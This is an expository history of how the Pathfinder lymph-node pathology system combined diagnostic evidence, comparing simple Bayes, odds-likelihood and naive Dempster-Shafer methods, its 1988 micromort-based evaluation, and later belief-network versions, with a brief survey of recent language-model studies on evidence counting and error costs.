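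The full theory takes a lot of computation to use, because *n* diseases form 2ⁿ sets. An early version of Pathfinder had 51 diseases, which form more than two quadrillion sets. The team therefore adopted a special case described by Jeffrey Barnett (not the Octo Barnett who worked with Gorry), which assigns mass only to single diseases and the whole frame. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988), Heckerman calls the result the naive Dempster-Shafer method and presents it as a warning of what "a group of novice researchers" can produce.

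The team gave every disease a frame of its own with two members, the disease and its absence. They rated evoking strengths on a scale from 0 to 1 and used each one as the mass on the disease. The remaining mass was uncommitted. Under Dempster's rule, the belief in a disease is then 1 minus the product of all the uncommitted masses:

Bel(disease) = 1 − (1 − ES₁) × (1 − ES₂) × …

where ES is the evoking strength of each finding for that disease. MYCIN's formula for two positive certainty factors is the same, since x + y − xy equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). But MYCIN also had negative factors. The naive method never puts mass on the absence of a disease, so no finding can lower a belief.

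### One patient, three answers

Heckerman used the probabilities in the following example to show how simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method diverge as evidence accumulates. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three equally likely diseases. The doctor observes ten findings, each with a probability of 0.8 in disease 1, 0.6 in disease 2 and 0.2 in disease 3. The findings are independent once the disease is known, so simple Bayes gives the correct answer.

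The odds-likelihood method also needs the probability of a finding in patients who do not have the disease:

P(finding | no disease) = [P(finding) − P(finding | disease) × P(disease)] / [1 − P(disease)]

Heckerman's paper misprints the denominator as P(finding), but his example uses the correct value. For disease 1, the denominator is 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The ratio is 1.2 for disease 2 and about 0.29 for disease 3.

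For the naive Dempster-Shafer method, the Pathfinder team calculated the evoking strength of a finding as the probability of the disease given that finding alone. For disease 1 this is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2), or 0.5. The values for the other two diseases are 0.375 and 0.125.

After one finding, all three methods agree on 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. After ten, they give these results:

| Method | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 |
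|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Odds-likelihood, as calculated | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Odds-likelihood, rescaled to total 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer, as calculated | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer, rescaled to total 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Simple Bayes compares the diseases directly. Each finding is a third more frequent in disease 1 than in disease 2, so ten such findings multiply the odds of disease 1 relative to disease 2 by about 18.

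The odds-likelihood method compares disease 2 with the average of the other two. This is correct for the first finding, and the ratio of 1.2 favors disease 2. But the first finding also makes disease 3 much less likely than disease 1. A patient without disease 2 now probably has disease 1, where the finding is more frequent. The correct ratio for the second finding is therefore 0.6/0.68, or 0.88, which counts against disease 2. By the tenth finding, the correct ratio has fallen to about 0.75. The method keeps multiplying the odds of disease 2 by 1.2, so diseases 1 and 2 both end with high probabilities. The three probabilities add up to 1.75, so the program has to rescale them.

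The naive method has two flaws. It cannot count evidence against a disease, so ten findings that are uncommon in disease 3 raise the belief in it from 0.125 to 0.74. It also counts the prior probability ten times, because every evoking strength includes it. If a finding is equally frequent in all three diseases, it does not help distinguish them. Its evoking strength is still one third for each disease, and ten such findings would raise the belief in every disease to 0.98.

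More evidence makes these errors worse. As the number of findings grows, simple Bayes approaches certainty about disease 1, the odds-likelihood method approaches an even split between diseases 1 and 2, and the naive method approaches the doctor's starting probabilities of one third for each disease.

Simple Bayes suits the example because its independence assumption holds there. When findings depend on one another, simple Bayes overcounts the evidence. The odds-likelihood method overcounts too, but Heckerman suspected that its tendency to level out the probabilities partly offsets the error.

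### The hidden assumptions

Simple Bayes assumes that findings are independent given each disease. The odds-likelihood method also assumes that they are independent given the absence of each disease. If there is only one disease to confirm or exclude, the two methods are the same. With three or more exclusive diseases, the absence of one is a mixture of the others, so the second assumption almost always fails.

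Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, illustrate this with three urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, one only white and one only black. You are given one of the urns at random, each equally likely, and you draw a ball, put it back and draw again. If the first ball is black, the probability that you have the mixed urn stays at one third. If the first ball is white and the second black, you must have the mixed urn. No single certainty factor for "black ball" can therefore be right in both cases. Simple Bayes handles both correctly, because the draws are independent once the urn is fixed.

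Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, proved how restrictive the two assumptions are together. Take *n* exclusive diseases, one of which the patient must have, and two findings E and F. Johnson wrote out both assumptions for each disease and added the resulting equations, which gives:

(n − 2) × P(E and F) = (n − 2) × P(E) × P(F)

With two diseases, both sides are zero and the equation imposes no restriction. With three or more, E and F must be independent in the whole group of patients. Returning to the equation for a single disease d, Johnson then obtained:

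[P(E) − P(E | d)] × [P(F) − P(F | d)] = 0

One of the brackets must be zero. The finding in that bracket is exactly as frequent among patients with disease d as among all patients, so it does not change the probability of d. Under the two assumptions, at most one finding can change the probability of any given disease.

An earlier paper had claimed that no finding could change any probability. Johnson disproved this with a case of four diseases, in which one finding changes the probabilities of the first two diseases and another changes those of the last two. Even the corrected result rules out ordinary diagnosis, where many findings bear on each disease. It also explains why the odds-likelihood probabilities in the example added up to more than 1.

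Johnson's result matters for the other methods because they are largely the odds-likelihood method in another form. Grosof (1985), in *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability*, proved that Dempster's rule multiplies likelihood ratios when each finding divides all its mass between a disease and its absence. A likelihood ratio L converts to B = L/(1 + L), where B is the mass on the disease. Heckerman and colleagues credit Grosof with the same result for Barnett's special case, but Barnett's version leaves some mass uncommitted, so Grosof's proof does not cover it. The naive formula also corresponds to multiplying ratios if 1 − ES is taken as 1/L, but every ratio is then at least 1. In the example, the ratio for disease 3 becomes 8/7, which favors the disease, when the true ratio is 2/7.

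Heckerman and Randolph Miller found a similar equivalence for the scoring scheme that QMR inherited from INTERNIST-1. The logarithms of likelihood ratios add, just as the scheme's points do. The philosopher Charles Peirce had noticed this in 1878 and called the logarithm the "weight of evidence", because such logarithms add up like weights on a scale. Heckerman and Miller's work led to QMR-DT, a version of QMR that used probabilities.

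Heckerman and colleagues concluded that the alternatives to simple Bayes still relied on its independence assumptions but made them harder to see. Researchers had criticized simple Bayes for these assumptions, which were explicit in its formula. Certainty factors required the same assumptions, and stronger ones when there were more than two mutually exclusive diseases.

### Whether rules can stand alone

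Builders liked rules partly because they seemed modular, meaning that one could add or remove a rule without changing the others. Heckerman and Horvitz distinguish two meanings of this claim. The program will certainly still run after someone adds a rule, but the old rules may no longer be correct.

A rule of logic holds regardless of how its premise was established or what else is known. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not meet, no matter how one learned that they are parallel. MYCIN applied its uncertain rules in the same way.

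Heckerman and colleagues test this with the example of a patient who has peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. A burst appendix can cause it, so a program might contain the rule "if peritonitis, then appendicitis" with a factor of 0.7. A ruptured ectopic pregnancy, one outside the womb, can also cause peritonitis. Now suppose the patient has vaginal bleeding, which suggests an ectopic pregnancy.

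The bleeding makes peritonitis more likely, so the rule makes appendicitis more likely too. If bleeding suggests ectopic pregnancy with a factor of 0.6, and ectopic pregnancy suggests peritonitis with a factor of 0.9, the chain gives appendicitis a factor of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A doctor would instead conclude that appendicitis has become less likely, because an ectopic pregnancy would account for the peritonitis.

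A rule that lowers belief in appendicitis when the patient has an ectopic pregnancy would be correct only if the patient also has signs of peritonitis, which the pregnancy could explain. Without those signs, the pregnancy should not affect the probability of appendicitis. To be right in every case, the builder would need a separate rule for each combination of observations, which means eight rules for three yes-or-no observations and more than a million for twenty. The same problem arises whenever two diseases can cause the same finding, which is very common in medicine.

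Heckerman acknowledges that certainty factors have one advantage over simple Bayes. Suppose a rigid abdomen and pain on release of pressure suggest peritonitis with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and peritonitis suggests appendicitis with a factor of 0.7. The program combines the first two factors into 0.95 for peritonitis, then multiplies by 0.7 to get 0.67 for appendicitis. The factor for appendicitis cannot exceed 0.7, however many signs of peritonitis the doctor reports. A simple Bayes program with no entry for peritonitis would treat each sign as separate evidence of appendicitis and give appendicitis too high a probability.

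Buchanan and Shortliffe conceded that many of MYCIN's rules were not modular in the stronger sense. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks as a way around many of the certainty-factor model's limitations. A belief network records the direct dependencies between quantities.

### What an expert can judge

Certainty factors and evoking strengths require the expert to judge how strongly a finding suggests a disease. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people are usually more comfortable judging in the other direction, from cause to effect. Physicians would rather estimate how often a disease produces a finding.

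Max Henrion, a researcher on uncertainty, offered an explanation. A disease produces a given finding at a fairly stable rate, as Warner's group had expected. But to judge how strongly the finding suggests the disease, an expert also has to consider how common the disease and the other possible causes are.

The Pathfinder team's expert, Bharat Nathwani, gave them both an evoking strength and a frequency for each disease and finding, because they first planned to copy INTERNIST-1's scoring. When they turned to Dempster-Shafer belief, they used only the evoking strengths. Nathwani kept insisting that his frequencies were much more reliable. The team eventually discarded his evoking strengths and calculated new ones from the frequencies with Bayes' theorem. He also found likelihood ratios much harder to judge than frequencies, so the team calculated the ratios too.

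This weakens Shortliffe and Buchanan's argument from missing data. Certainty factors depend on expert judgment as much as estimated probabilities do, and experts find certainty factors harder to judge. The later version of Pathfinder contained more than 14,000 probabilities, some around one in a million. Heckerman and colleagues thought measuring these in patients would take far too much time and money, so they took most of them from experts. They could also revise the estimates with Bayes' theorem if data became available.

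Shafer's argument about ignorance is harder to dismiss. A range from 0.3 to 1 shows that the evidence is thin, which a single probability does not show. Grosof agreed that this makes the full theory richer than certainty factors. But a program must keep both numbers to get the benefit, and Pathfinder's naive version displayed only one. Grosof also pointed out that leaving out the prior probability amounts to assuming one. In his special case, the assumed prior is an even chance that the patient has the disease, which for a rare disease is a far worse estimate than a doctor's rough guess.

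The change to frequencies also let the Pathfinder team compare simple Bayes, the odds-likelihood method and the naive Dempster-Shafer method without changing the medical knowledge, because all three could now use the same frequencies and prior probabilities.

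## Comparing the formulas on real cases: the 1988 Pathfinder experiment

After dropping their rule-based prototype, the Pathfinder team built a version that used the naive Dempster-Shafer method. Bharat Nathwani, their expert, tried it on real and imaginary cases and was satisfied with its diagnoses. The team then realized that the numbers he had given them could serve as probabilities. Without telling him, they switched the program to simple Bayes, using the same numbers and treating every disease as equally common. Heckerman recalls that after several cases Nathwani said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

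Other researchers did not expect the choice of formula to matter much. At each of the first three workshops on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, at least one speaker argued that it does not change the conclusions of large practical systems. Wise and Henrion, in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, treated the question as open. Proofs about hidden assumptions could not settle it, because they do not show how often a faulty formula leads to a wrong diagnosis. In 1988 Heckerman published a formal test of simple Bayes, the odds-likelihood method and the naive Dempster-Shafer method.

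### Cases and procedure

At the time, Pathfinder covered 51 diseases: 24 benign ones, 9 types of Hodgkin's disease and 18 other lymphomas. Because all three methods used the same medical knowledge, any difference in their answers came from the formula. The team had already merged the findings that most obviously depended on one another. For example, they had combined the size and distribution of dead tissue into one finding with four possible values, such as "extensive and focal".

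Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis repeated. All were more than four months old, which made it less likely that Nathwani would remember them. Including each diagnosis only once overrepresented rare diseases, so Heckerman weighted each case by how common its true diagnosis was. Nathwani judged 70 percent of the cases harder than average, and half had more defects than usual, such as tears and poor preservation.

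A pathology resident examined the slides and entered every notable finding. Nathwani could not do this himself, because he would have seen more in the slides than the program received. The resident did not see Pathfinder's suggestions about what to look for next, so their quality could not affect the comparison.

Nathwani received two sheets for each case. The first listed the resident's findings and all 51 diseases, and he assigned each disease a probability. The second also showed the three methods' answers in random order, each rescaled to total 1 so that he could not tell which were true probabilities. He rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how accurately it reflected his beliefs, then assigned his own probabilities again.

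This produced two gold standards. The "descriptive" standard used the probabilities Nathwani gave unaided, and the "informed" standard used those he gave after seeing the methods' answers. Heckerman hoped the second assessment would let Nathwani correct gross oversights, such as forgetting a rare disease.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Heckerman judged the program against an expert's opinion, even though the patient's actual disease was known, because he wanted to identify good decisions, meaning those that fit what the decision maker knows and prefers. A good decision can still have a bad outcome through bad luck.

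*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) gives an example in which the findings imply a 0.7 chance of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and a 0.3 chance of mononucleosis, a benign infection. The patient turns out to have mononucleosis. A program that gave exactly those probabilities would have interpreted the findings correctly, yet it would score worse than one that overrated mononucleosis. Such bad luck averages out over many cases, but the experiment had only 26.

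Errors in reading the slides were a more serious obstacle. The true diagnosis may rest on expensive tests or the later course of the illness, while the program has only the resident's list of findings. In a separate study, the team found that when they used the true disease as the gold standard, a nonexpert's reading errors completely hid the difference between two versions of Pathfinder. Having an expert enter the findings did not reveal the difference either, because experts tend to recognize the disease at once and then report mostly the features that confirm it, and both versions did well on such lists.

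Using Nathwani's reading of the resident's list avoided these problems. But under this design no method could score better than Nathwani, even if its probabilities were closer to the truth than his.

### Measuring harm in micromorts

The ratings measured how closely each method matched Nathwani's beliefs, but Heckerman also wanted to know how much the errors would hurt a patient. If a patient with a viral infection is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease, the only real harm is a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. If a patient with Hodgkin's disease is misdiagnosed with a viral infection, treatment starts only when major symptoms appear, and by then the chance of a cure has fallen from 90 percent to less than 20 percent.

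He therefore needed a number, called a diagnostic utility, for every pair of a true disease and a stated disease. The 51 diseases made 2,601 pairs. Nathwani reduced the work by grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook, such as the nine types of Hodgkin's disease. This left 26 groups and 676 pairs.

The team had to express all the utilities in one unit, whether the harm was a course of pills or a likely death, so they used the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. For serious harms, they asked Nathwani to imagine that he had the disease, had received the wrong diagnosis, and could take a pill that would either cure him or kill him at once. They used the highest risk of death he would accept as the measure of how bad the situation was.

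They asked what he would pay to avoid each minor harm, and he said $100 for the antibiotics. To convert dollars into micromorts, they asked what he would pay to avoid various small risks of death, and his answers implied about $10 per micromort. Taking the antibiotics was therefore as bad for him as a risk of 10 micromorts. In later papers the team gave his rate as $20, which would halve the micromort values of the minor harms and leave those of the serious ones unchanged.

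The conversion works only for small risks. Someone who would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 would not agree to certain death for $10 million. The decision analyst Ronald Howard had proposed a model in which the price a person demands is proportional to the risk below about one in a thousand, then rises steeply until no sum is enough.

Nathwani first ranked the diseases by how bad it would be to have each one and be correctly diagnosed. He revised the order substantially when he had to put a price on each outcome. Halfway through, he said, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!"

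With the utilities in hand, Heckerman calculated the loss from each method's diagnosis:

loss = the sum over all diseases d of P(d) × [U(d, best diagnosis) − U(d, method's diagnosis)]

where P(d) is Nathwani's informed probability and U(d, x) is the utility of having disease d and receiving diagnosis x. The best diagnosis is the one with the highest expected utility under Nathwani's probabilities. Each method's diagnosis was simply the disease it ranked first.

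A less probable diagnosis can be the better one. Suppose mononucleosis has a probability of 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease 0.1. Suppose also, for illustration, that missing Hodgkin's disease is a loss of 700,000 micromorts and treating it needlessly is a loss of 50,000. Diagnosing mononucleosis then has an expected loss of 70,000 micromorts (0.1 × 700,000), which is 25,000 more than the 45,000 (0.9 × 50,000) for diagnosing Hodgkin's disease. For a patient who dreads chemotherapy twice as much, the expected loss from diagnosing Hodgkin's disease doubles to 90,000, and mononucleosis becomes the better diagnosis.

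Because patients differ in this way, the team had Pathfinder display its probabilities and leave the diagnosis to the pathologist. Heckerman and colleagues found that the recommended diagnosis could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's. Pathfinder did recommend what to observe next, because that advice was much less sensitive to the utilities. It often stayed similar even with a crude set that penalized only confusing a benign disease with a malignant one.

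### Results

In two of the 26 cases, Nathwani found the list of findings confusing, and both simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method gave every disease a probability of zero. Heckerman dropped these two cases. The table gives the results for the other 24, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Expert rating, 0 to 10 | Average loss, in micromorts | Agreement with the best diagnosis |
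|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 (1.17) | 831 (4,078) | 17 of 24 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 (1.95) | 831 (4,078) | 17 of 24 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 (0.17) | 10,587 (19,101) | 12 of 24 |

The naive Dempster-Shafer method did far worse than the others. Its extra loss of nearly 10,000 micromorts equals about an additional one-in-100 chance of death for each patient. The losses varied widely because most cases added no loss and a few added a great deal. Even so, a permutation test gave a significance level of 0.004, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

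For comparison, the average patient's illness itself cost about 206,000 micromorts under the best possible diagnosis, or roughly a one-in-five chance of death.

The evidence that simple Bayes beats the odds-likelihood method is much weaker. The two had the same average loss and agreed with the best diagnosis equally often. They differed only in the ratings, at a significance level of 0.07. Heckerman called this significant, though it misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. Later summaries made stronger claims. Heckerman and colleagues wrote in 1992 that simple Bayes had been more accurate than the certainty-factor model, which the odds-likelihood method had stood in for. A Stanford teaching slide, *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, describes simple Bayes as "considerably better" than both certainty factors and Dempster-Shafer belief.

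Heckerman also tried choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility under simple Bayes, but this lowered the loss by only 20 micromorts, to 811. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95 percent of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so weighing utilities could make little difference. However, the resident had entered every notable finding, and a pathologist who stopped earlier would face more uncertainty.

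Seeing the three methods' answers barely changed Nathwani's mind. The best diagnosis under the probabilities he gave before seeing them was only 84 micromorts worse than the best one under the probabilities he gave afterward.

### Why the two measures disagreed

The loss depends only on the disease a method ranks first, and only if a different choice would matter to the patient, whereas the rating covers the whole list of probabilities. So simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method could have the same loss even if Nathwani preferred one list to the other. Heckerman also thought that experts are oversensitive to diagnostic errors because their reputations are at stake.

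In all but one case, simple Bayes concentrated more of the probability on its leading diseases. Nathwani usually preferred this, but in five cases he preferred the odds-likelihood method's more even spread of probability. Heckerman attributed those five cases to subtle dependencies that the team had not merged, which had made simple Bayes too confident.

The naive Dempster-Shafer method ranked the best diagnosis first in half the cases, but Nathwani rated its answers close to zero. Rescaled beliefs can be nearly equal across many diseases, in which case the first-ranked disease may be right even though the numbers are useless.

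Heckerman thought the method failed because it counted the priors repeatedly and could not lower a belief. He suspected that the second flaw, which made the method ignore contrary evidence, did more damage, though he did not test the two separately.

Nathwani had been satisfied with an earlier version of Pathfinder that used the Dempster-Shafer formula when he had nothing to compare it with. An expert's approval of a program built from his own knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the program's formula is sound.

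### How far the result reaches

Heckerman claimed only that the choice of formula *can* affect performance in a large practical system. A result from one field was enough to refute the claim made at the workshops, but it could not show which formula is best in other fields.

Nathwani supplied the probabilities, the utilities, both gold standards and the ratings. The experiment therefore measured which formula best reproduced his conclusions from his own estimates, not how often each formula found the patient's disease. When Heckerman and Nathwani later compared two versions of Pathfinder on 53 cases, Nathwani was again the judge.

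The two methods compared with simple Bayes were also simplified versions of the theories behind them. The naive Dempster-Shafer method left out much of the full theory, and the odds-likelihood method had none of MYCIN's chains of rules. Heckerman suggested repeating the test with an expert willing to judge likelihood ratios directly.

In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues let people supply numbers in each method's own form. Participants learned a simple invented subject through practice trials, and each built an expert system using one of six randomly assigned methods. Systems using the methods of EMYCIN, which is MYCIN without its medical knowledge, and PROSPECTOR, a program for finding mineral deposits, were significantly less accurate on certain types of problem. Systems using Dempster-Shafer theory were not among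 the less accurate ones, which supports attributing the 1988 result to Pathfinder's version of the theory.

Simple Bayes multiplies probabilities, so a single zero eliminates a disease whatever the other findings show. If every disease has a zero for at least one of the patient's findings, the program has no diagnosis left. The naive Dempster-Shafer method cannot fail in this way, so leaving out the two cases helped its competitors, but two cases were too few to change the ranking. Even if simple Bayes had been rated 0 and the naive method 10 in both, their averages across all 26 cases, counted equally, would have been about 7.9 and 0.8.

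Some of Nathwani's zeros were wrong. He had said that clusters of epithelioid histiocytes, a type of immune cell, never occur in most of the diseases. Heckerman and Nathwani report that Nathwani saw small numbers of them in unexpected places while evaluating the program, and that this error hurt its performance in many cases. *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance* reports that incorrect zeros caused misdiagnoses in 10 percent of cases. An expert who says "never" usually means "so rarely that I have not seen it", and a formula that multiplies probabilities needs a small number for that instead of a zero.

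### Rules against a belief network on liver disease

A later comparison used recorded diagnoses as the gold standard instead of an expert's opinion. In *Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Onísko, Lucas and Druzdzel (2001) tested two liver disease programs built by separate groups. The Dutch program used rules with certainty factors, which were developed in about 150 hours of meetings with a liver specialist. The Polish program used a belief network. Experts spent about 50 hours on its structure, and the builders calculated its probabilities from patient records.

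The programs had 46 findings in common, but only one shared disease had enough patients for a test: primary biliary cirrhosis (PBC), which destroys the small bile ducts. The researchers had records of 699 patients from Warsaw and 181 from Rotterdam. They counted the network as reaching a conclusion only when a probability passed 50 percent. When they trained and tested it on patients from the same city, they left each patient out of the training data for that patient's test.

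| Program | Tested on | PBC patients identified | Other patients correctly cleared | Wrong | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Warsaw | 174 of 280 | 85 of 419 | 26 | 414 |
| Network trained on Warsaw | Warsaw | 263 of 280 | 190 of 419 | 74 | 172 |
| Network trained on Rotterdam | Warsaw | 170 of 280 | 76 of 419 | 21 | 432 |
| Rules | Rotterdam | 11 of 15 | 143 of 166 | 3 | 24 |
| Network trained on Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 12 of 15 | 65 of 166 | 4 | 100 |
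| Network trained on Warsaw | Rotterdam | 14 of 15 | 71 of 166 | 58 | 38 |

On the Warsaw patients, the network trained on Warsaw data identified many more cases of PBC than the rules did. The network trained on Rotterdam data did no better than the rules, so the advantage came from local data and not from the formula alone. On the Rotterdam patients, the rules were right about twice as often as the network trained on Rotterdam data. Onísko and colleagues note that each program was generally more accurate on patients from its original source.

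The rules often reached no conclusion because a rule applies only when the record satisfies all its conditions, and many records were incomplete. The researchers intended this because they considered giving no answer better than giving a wrong one.

The network trained on Warsaw data wrongly diagnosed PBC in 57 Rotterdam patients. The researchers saw signs of overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training data. The difference in prevalence may also have contributed, since 40 percent of the Warsaw patients had PBC, compared with 8 percent of the Rotterdam patients. A network that learns its prior probabilities from one hospital's patients applies those probabilities to patients at the next.

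This study is less informative about the formulas than the Pathfinder experiment, because the two programs it compared differed in their knowledge as well as their method. But it included real diagnoses and patients from a second hospital, which the Pathfinder experiment lacked.

### The same questions with language models

Researchers now study similar questions in large language models, which learn from text and have no explicit formula for combining findings. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a design close to Heckerman's, giving two methods nearly the same knowledge. They counted how often diseases and findings appear together in the text used to train a language model, then applied simple Bayes to the counts. They added a small constant to every count to avoid the problem of zeros.

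On 719 multiple-choice diagnosis questions, simple Bayes scored 46.7 percent and OLMo 7B, a language model trained on the same text, scored 44.1 percent. With a similar body of text, simple Bayes scored 44.5 percent and the larger LLaMA 65B scored 47.0 percent. Both language models are far weaker than those of 2026, so these results do not show that simple Bayes would match a current model.

Overcounting is still a risk when pieces of evidence share a source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four current models puzzles that each had an exact Bayesian answer. Each puzzle had six reports, three from each of two sources, and the prompt included how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. The researchers then tested a common remedy, an instruction to count each source only once.

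When the reports were in fact independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly and became less accurate. Their error rose by almost exactly the amount built into the rule, so their answers without the rule must have been nearly perfect. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also became less accurate in that case, but it became more accurate when the reports from each source were copies of one another.

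Researchers have also returned to scoring by harm. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets different penalties for wrong answers across 15,000 questions from medicine and other fields. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 percent of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62 percent, yet Gemini had the higher utility score. It declined 92 percent of the questions that had no proper answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62 percent. Instead of asking people questions like Nathwani's about the magic pill, the researchers had language models judge how serious each error would be, then checked a sample of those judgments against human opinion.

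*First, do NOHARM* (2025) found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. Most were failures to recommend something the patient needed. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

A model can also estimate a patient's risk well but fail to account for how harmful each kind of error is. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four older language models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient had a high or low risk of diabetes. The researchers could recover each patient's risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as conventional statistical methods predict it. But when the prompts varied how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, the answers shifted consistently in the right direction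 in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. Pathfinder kept probabilities and utilities separate, so its builders could replace one patient's preferences with another's and see exactly which recommendations changed.

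## Representing findings that depend on one another: the second Pathfinder

Simple Bayes had seemed too confident in five cases in the 1988 experiment, and Heckerman attributed this to findings that depended on one another. The team then built a version of Pathfinder that represented these dependencies in a belief network. Heckerman and Nathwani call this version Pathfinder 2 and the earlier one, which used simple Bayes, Pathfinder 1. Both covered more than 60 diseases.

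### How dependent findings mislead simple Bayes

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a program ignores the link between abundant follicles and the loss of the sinuses, the channels between follicles. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, A or B. Follicles are abundant in 80 percent of patients with A and 20 percent of those with B. In both diseases, the sinuses are gone in 90 percent of nodes with abundant follicles and 10 percent of other nodes.

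Overall, then, the sinuses are gone in 74 percent of patients with disease A (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26 percent of those with disease B. A simple Bayes program stores only these overall figures. It gives disease A the following probabilities:

| Follicles | Sinuses | Simple Bayes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | Gone | 92% | 80% |
| Abundant | Intact | 58% | 80% |
| Not abundant | Gone | 42% | 20% |
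| Not abundant | Intact | 8% | 20% |

Once the pathologist has reported the follicles, the sinuses provide no further evidence about the disease. Simple Bayes counts the same evidence twice when the two findings agree, and when they disagree it treats the sinuses as evidence against the follicles. A third finding that depended on the follicles in the same way would raise the 92 percent to 97.

### What a belief network adds

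A belief network corrects this with an arrow from follicles to sinuses. The arrow means that the probability of losing the sinuses depends on the follicles as well as on the disease. For each finding, the program stores separate probabilities for every combination of the things that point to it, and multiplies them:

P(disease and findings) = P(disease) × the product, over all findings, of P(finding | disease and any findings that point to it)

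If the follicles are abundant and the sinuses are gone, the product of the two findings' probabilities is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for disease A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for disease B. The odds are 4 to 1 in favor of disease A, a probability of 80 percent, which is correct. If no arrow connects two findings directly or through other findings, the expert is asserting that they are independent once the disease is known. A network can therefore represent only the few dependencies that matter.

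In Pathfinder 2, the sinuses had arrows from the disease, the number of follicles and the state of the remaining tissue, while dead tissue had an arrow only from the disease. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) describes two recurring patterns. One finding can make another irrelevant; for example, the shape of the nuclei in small lymph cells does not matter if there are no such cells. One type of cell or structure also tends to crowd out others, because a lymph node has limited room.

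Each arrow increases the number of probabilities the program needs. If a finding depends on two others with five possible values each, the program needs 25 sets of probabilities for it in each disease instead of one. Pathfinder 1 needed 16,620 probabilities, and Pathfinder 2 needed 74,854.

### Similarity networks

In 1986 Heckerman and Nathwani tried to draw the network directly and failed. Nathwani was uncomfortable judging whether two findings depended on each other across the whole range of lymph-node diseases. The solution, described in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991), was to ask Nathwani about two diseases at a time.

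The expert first draws a graph that links similar diseases. Heckerman's memoir, *Heckerthoughts* (2023), explains that a link means the expert is comfortable thinking about which findings distinguish the two diseases. For each link, the expert then assumes that the patient has one of those two diseases and draws a small belief network that includes only the findings that help to tell them apart.

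Heckerman illustrates the method with five causes of sore throat. To distinguish a streptococcal infection from a viral one, the expert drew arrows from fever and abdominal pain to "toxic appearance", because a patient with either is more likely to look seriously ill. He drew no arrow from the disease to fever, because temperature alone does not separate these two infections. For another pair, a tonsil infection and an abscess beside the tonsil, he judged all the findings independent. The quality of the patient's voice helped to distinguish this pair but not the first.

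A program then combines the small networks into a full network that contains every finding and arrow in any of them. Heckerman proved that the full network is valid if a chain of links joins every disease to every other and certain technical conditions hold. Sixty diseases form 1,770 pairs, but 59 links are enough to join them.

Linked diseases resemble each other, so few findings distinguish them. The network for two types of Hodgkin's disease that pathologists often confuse contained only three findings: the number of follicles, the sinuses and the remaining tissue.

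### Partitions and the cost of building

Heckerman's second tool, the partition, reduced the number of probabilities the expert had to supply. For each finding, the expert groups the diseases in which it is equally likely and gives one set of probabilities per group. In the sore-throat example, fever is as common in the streptococcal infection as in the viral one, so the expert gives one set of probabilities for both.

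Nathwani had to judge 13,736 of Pathfinder 2's probabilities, and partitions supplied the other 61,118. That was fewer judgments than Pathfinder 1 had required, even though the new network was more than four times as large.

| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining diseases and findings | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Building the similarity network | none | 35 hours |
| Judging probabilities | 40 hours | 39 hours |
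| Probabilities needed | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities Nathwani judged | 16,620 | 13,736 |

Heckerman and Nathwani give the totals as about 48 hours for the first version and 85 for Pathfinder 2, although the stages listed for Pathfinder 2 add up to 82. Nathwani assessed one probability every ten seconds on average. These totals exclude the utilities, which took about 60 more hours and served both versions.

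### Choosing the next observation

Early versions of Pathfinder recommended whichever observation would tell the pathologist most about the disease. This treated all diseases as equally serious and all tests as equally expensive. The team later used Nathwani's utilities to calculate what each observation was worth to the patient, still looking only one observation ahead:

value of an observation = expected loss with the best diagnosis now − average expected loss with the best diagnosis after the observation

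The program subtracts each observation's cost from its value and recommends the one with the highest net value. If none has a net value above zero, the pathologist should stop.

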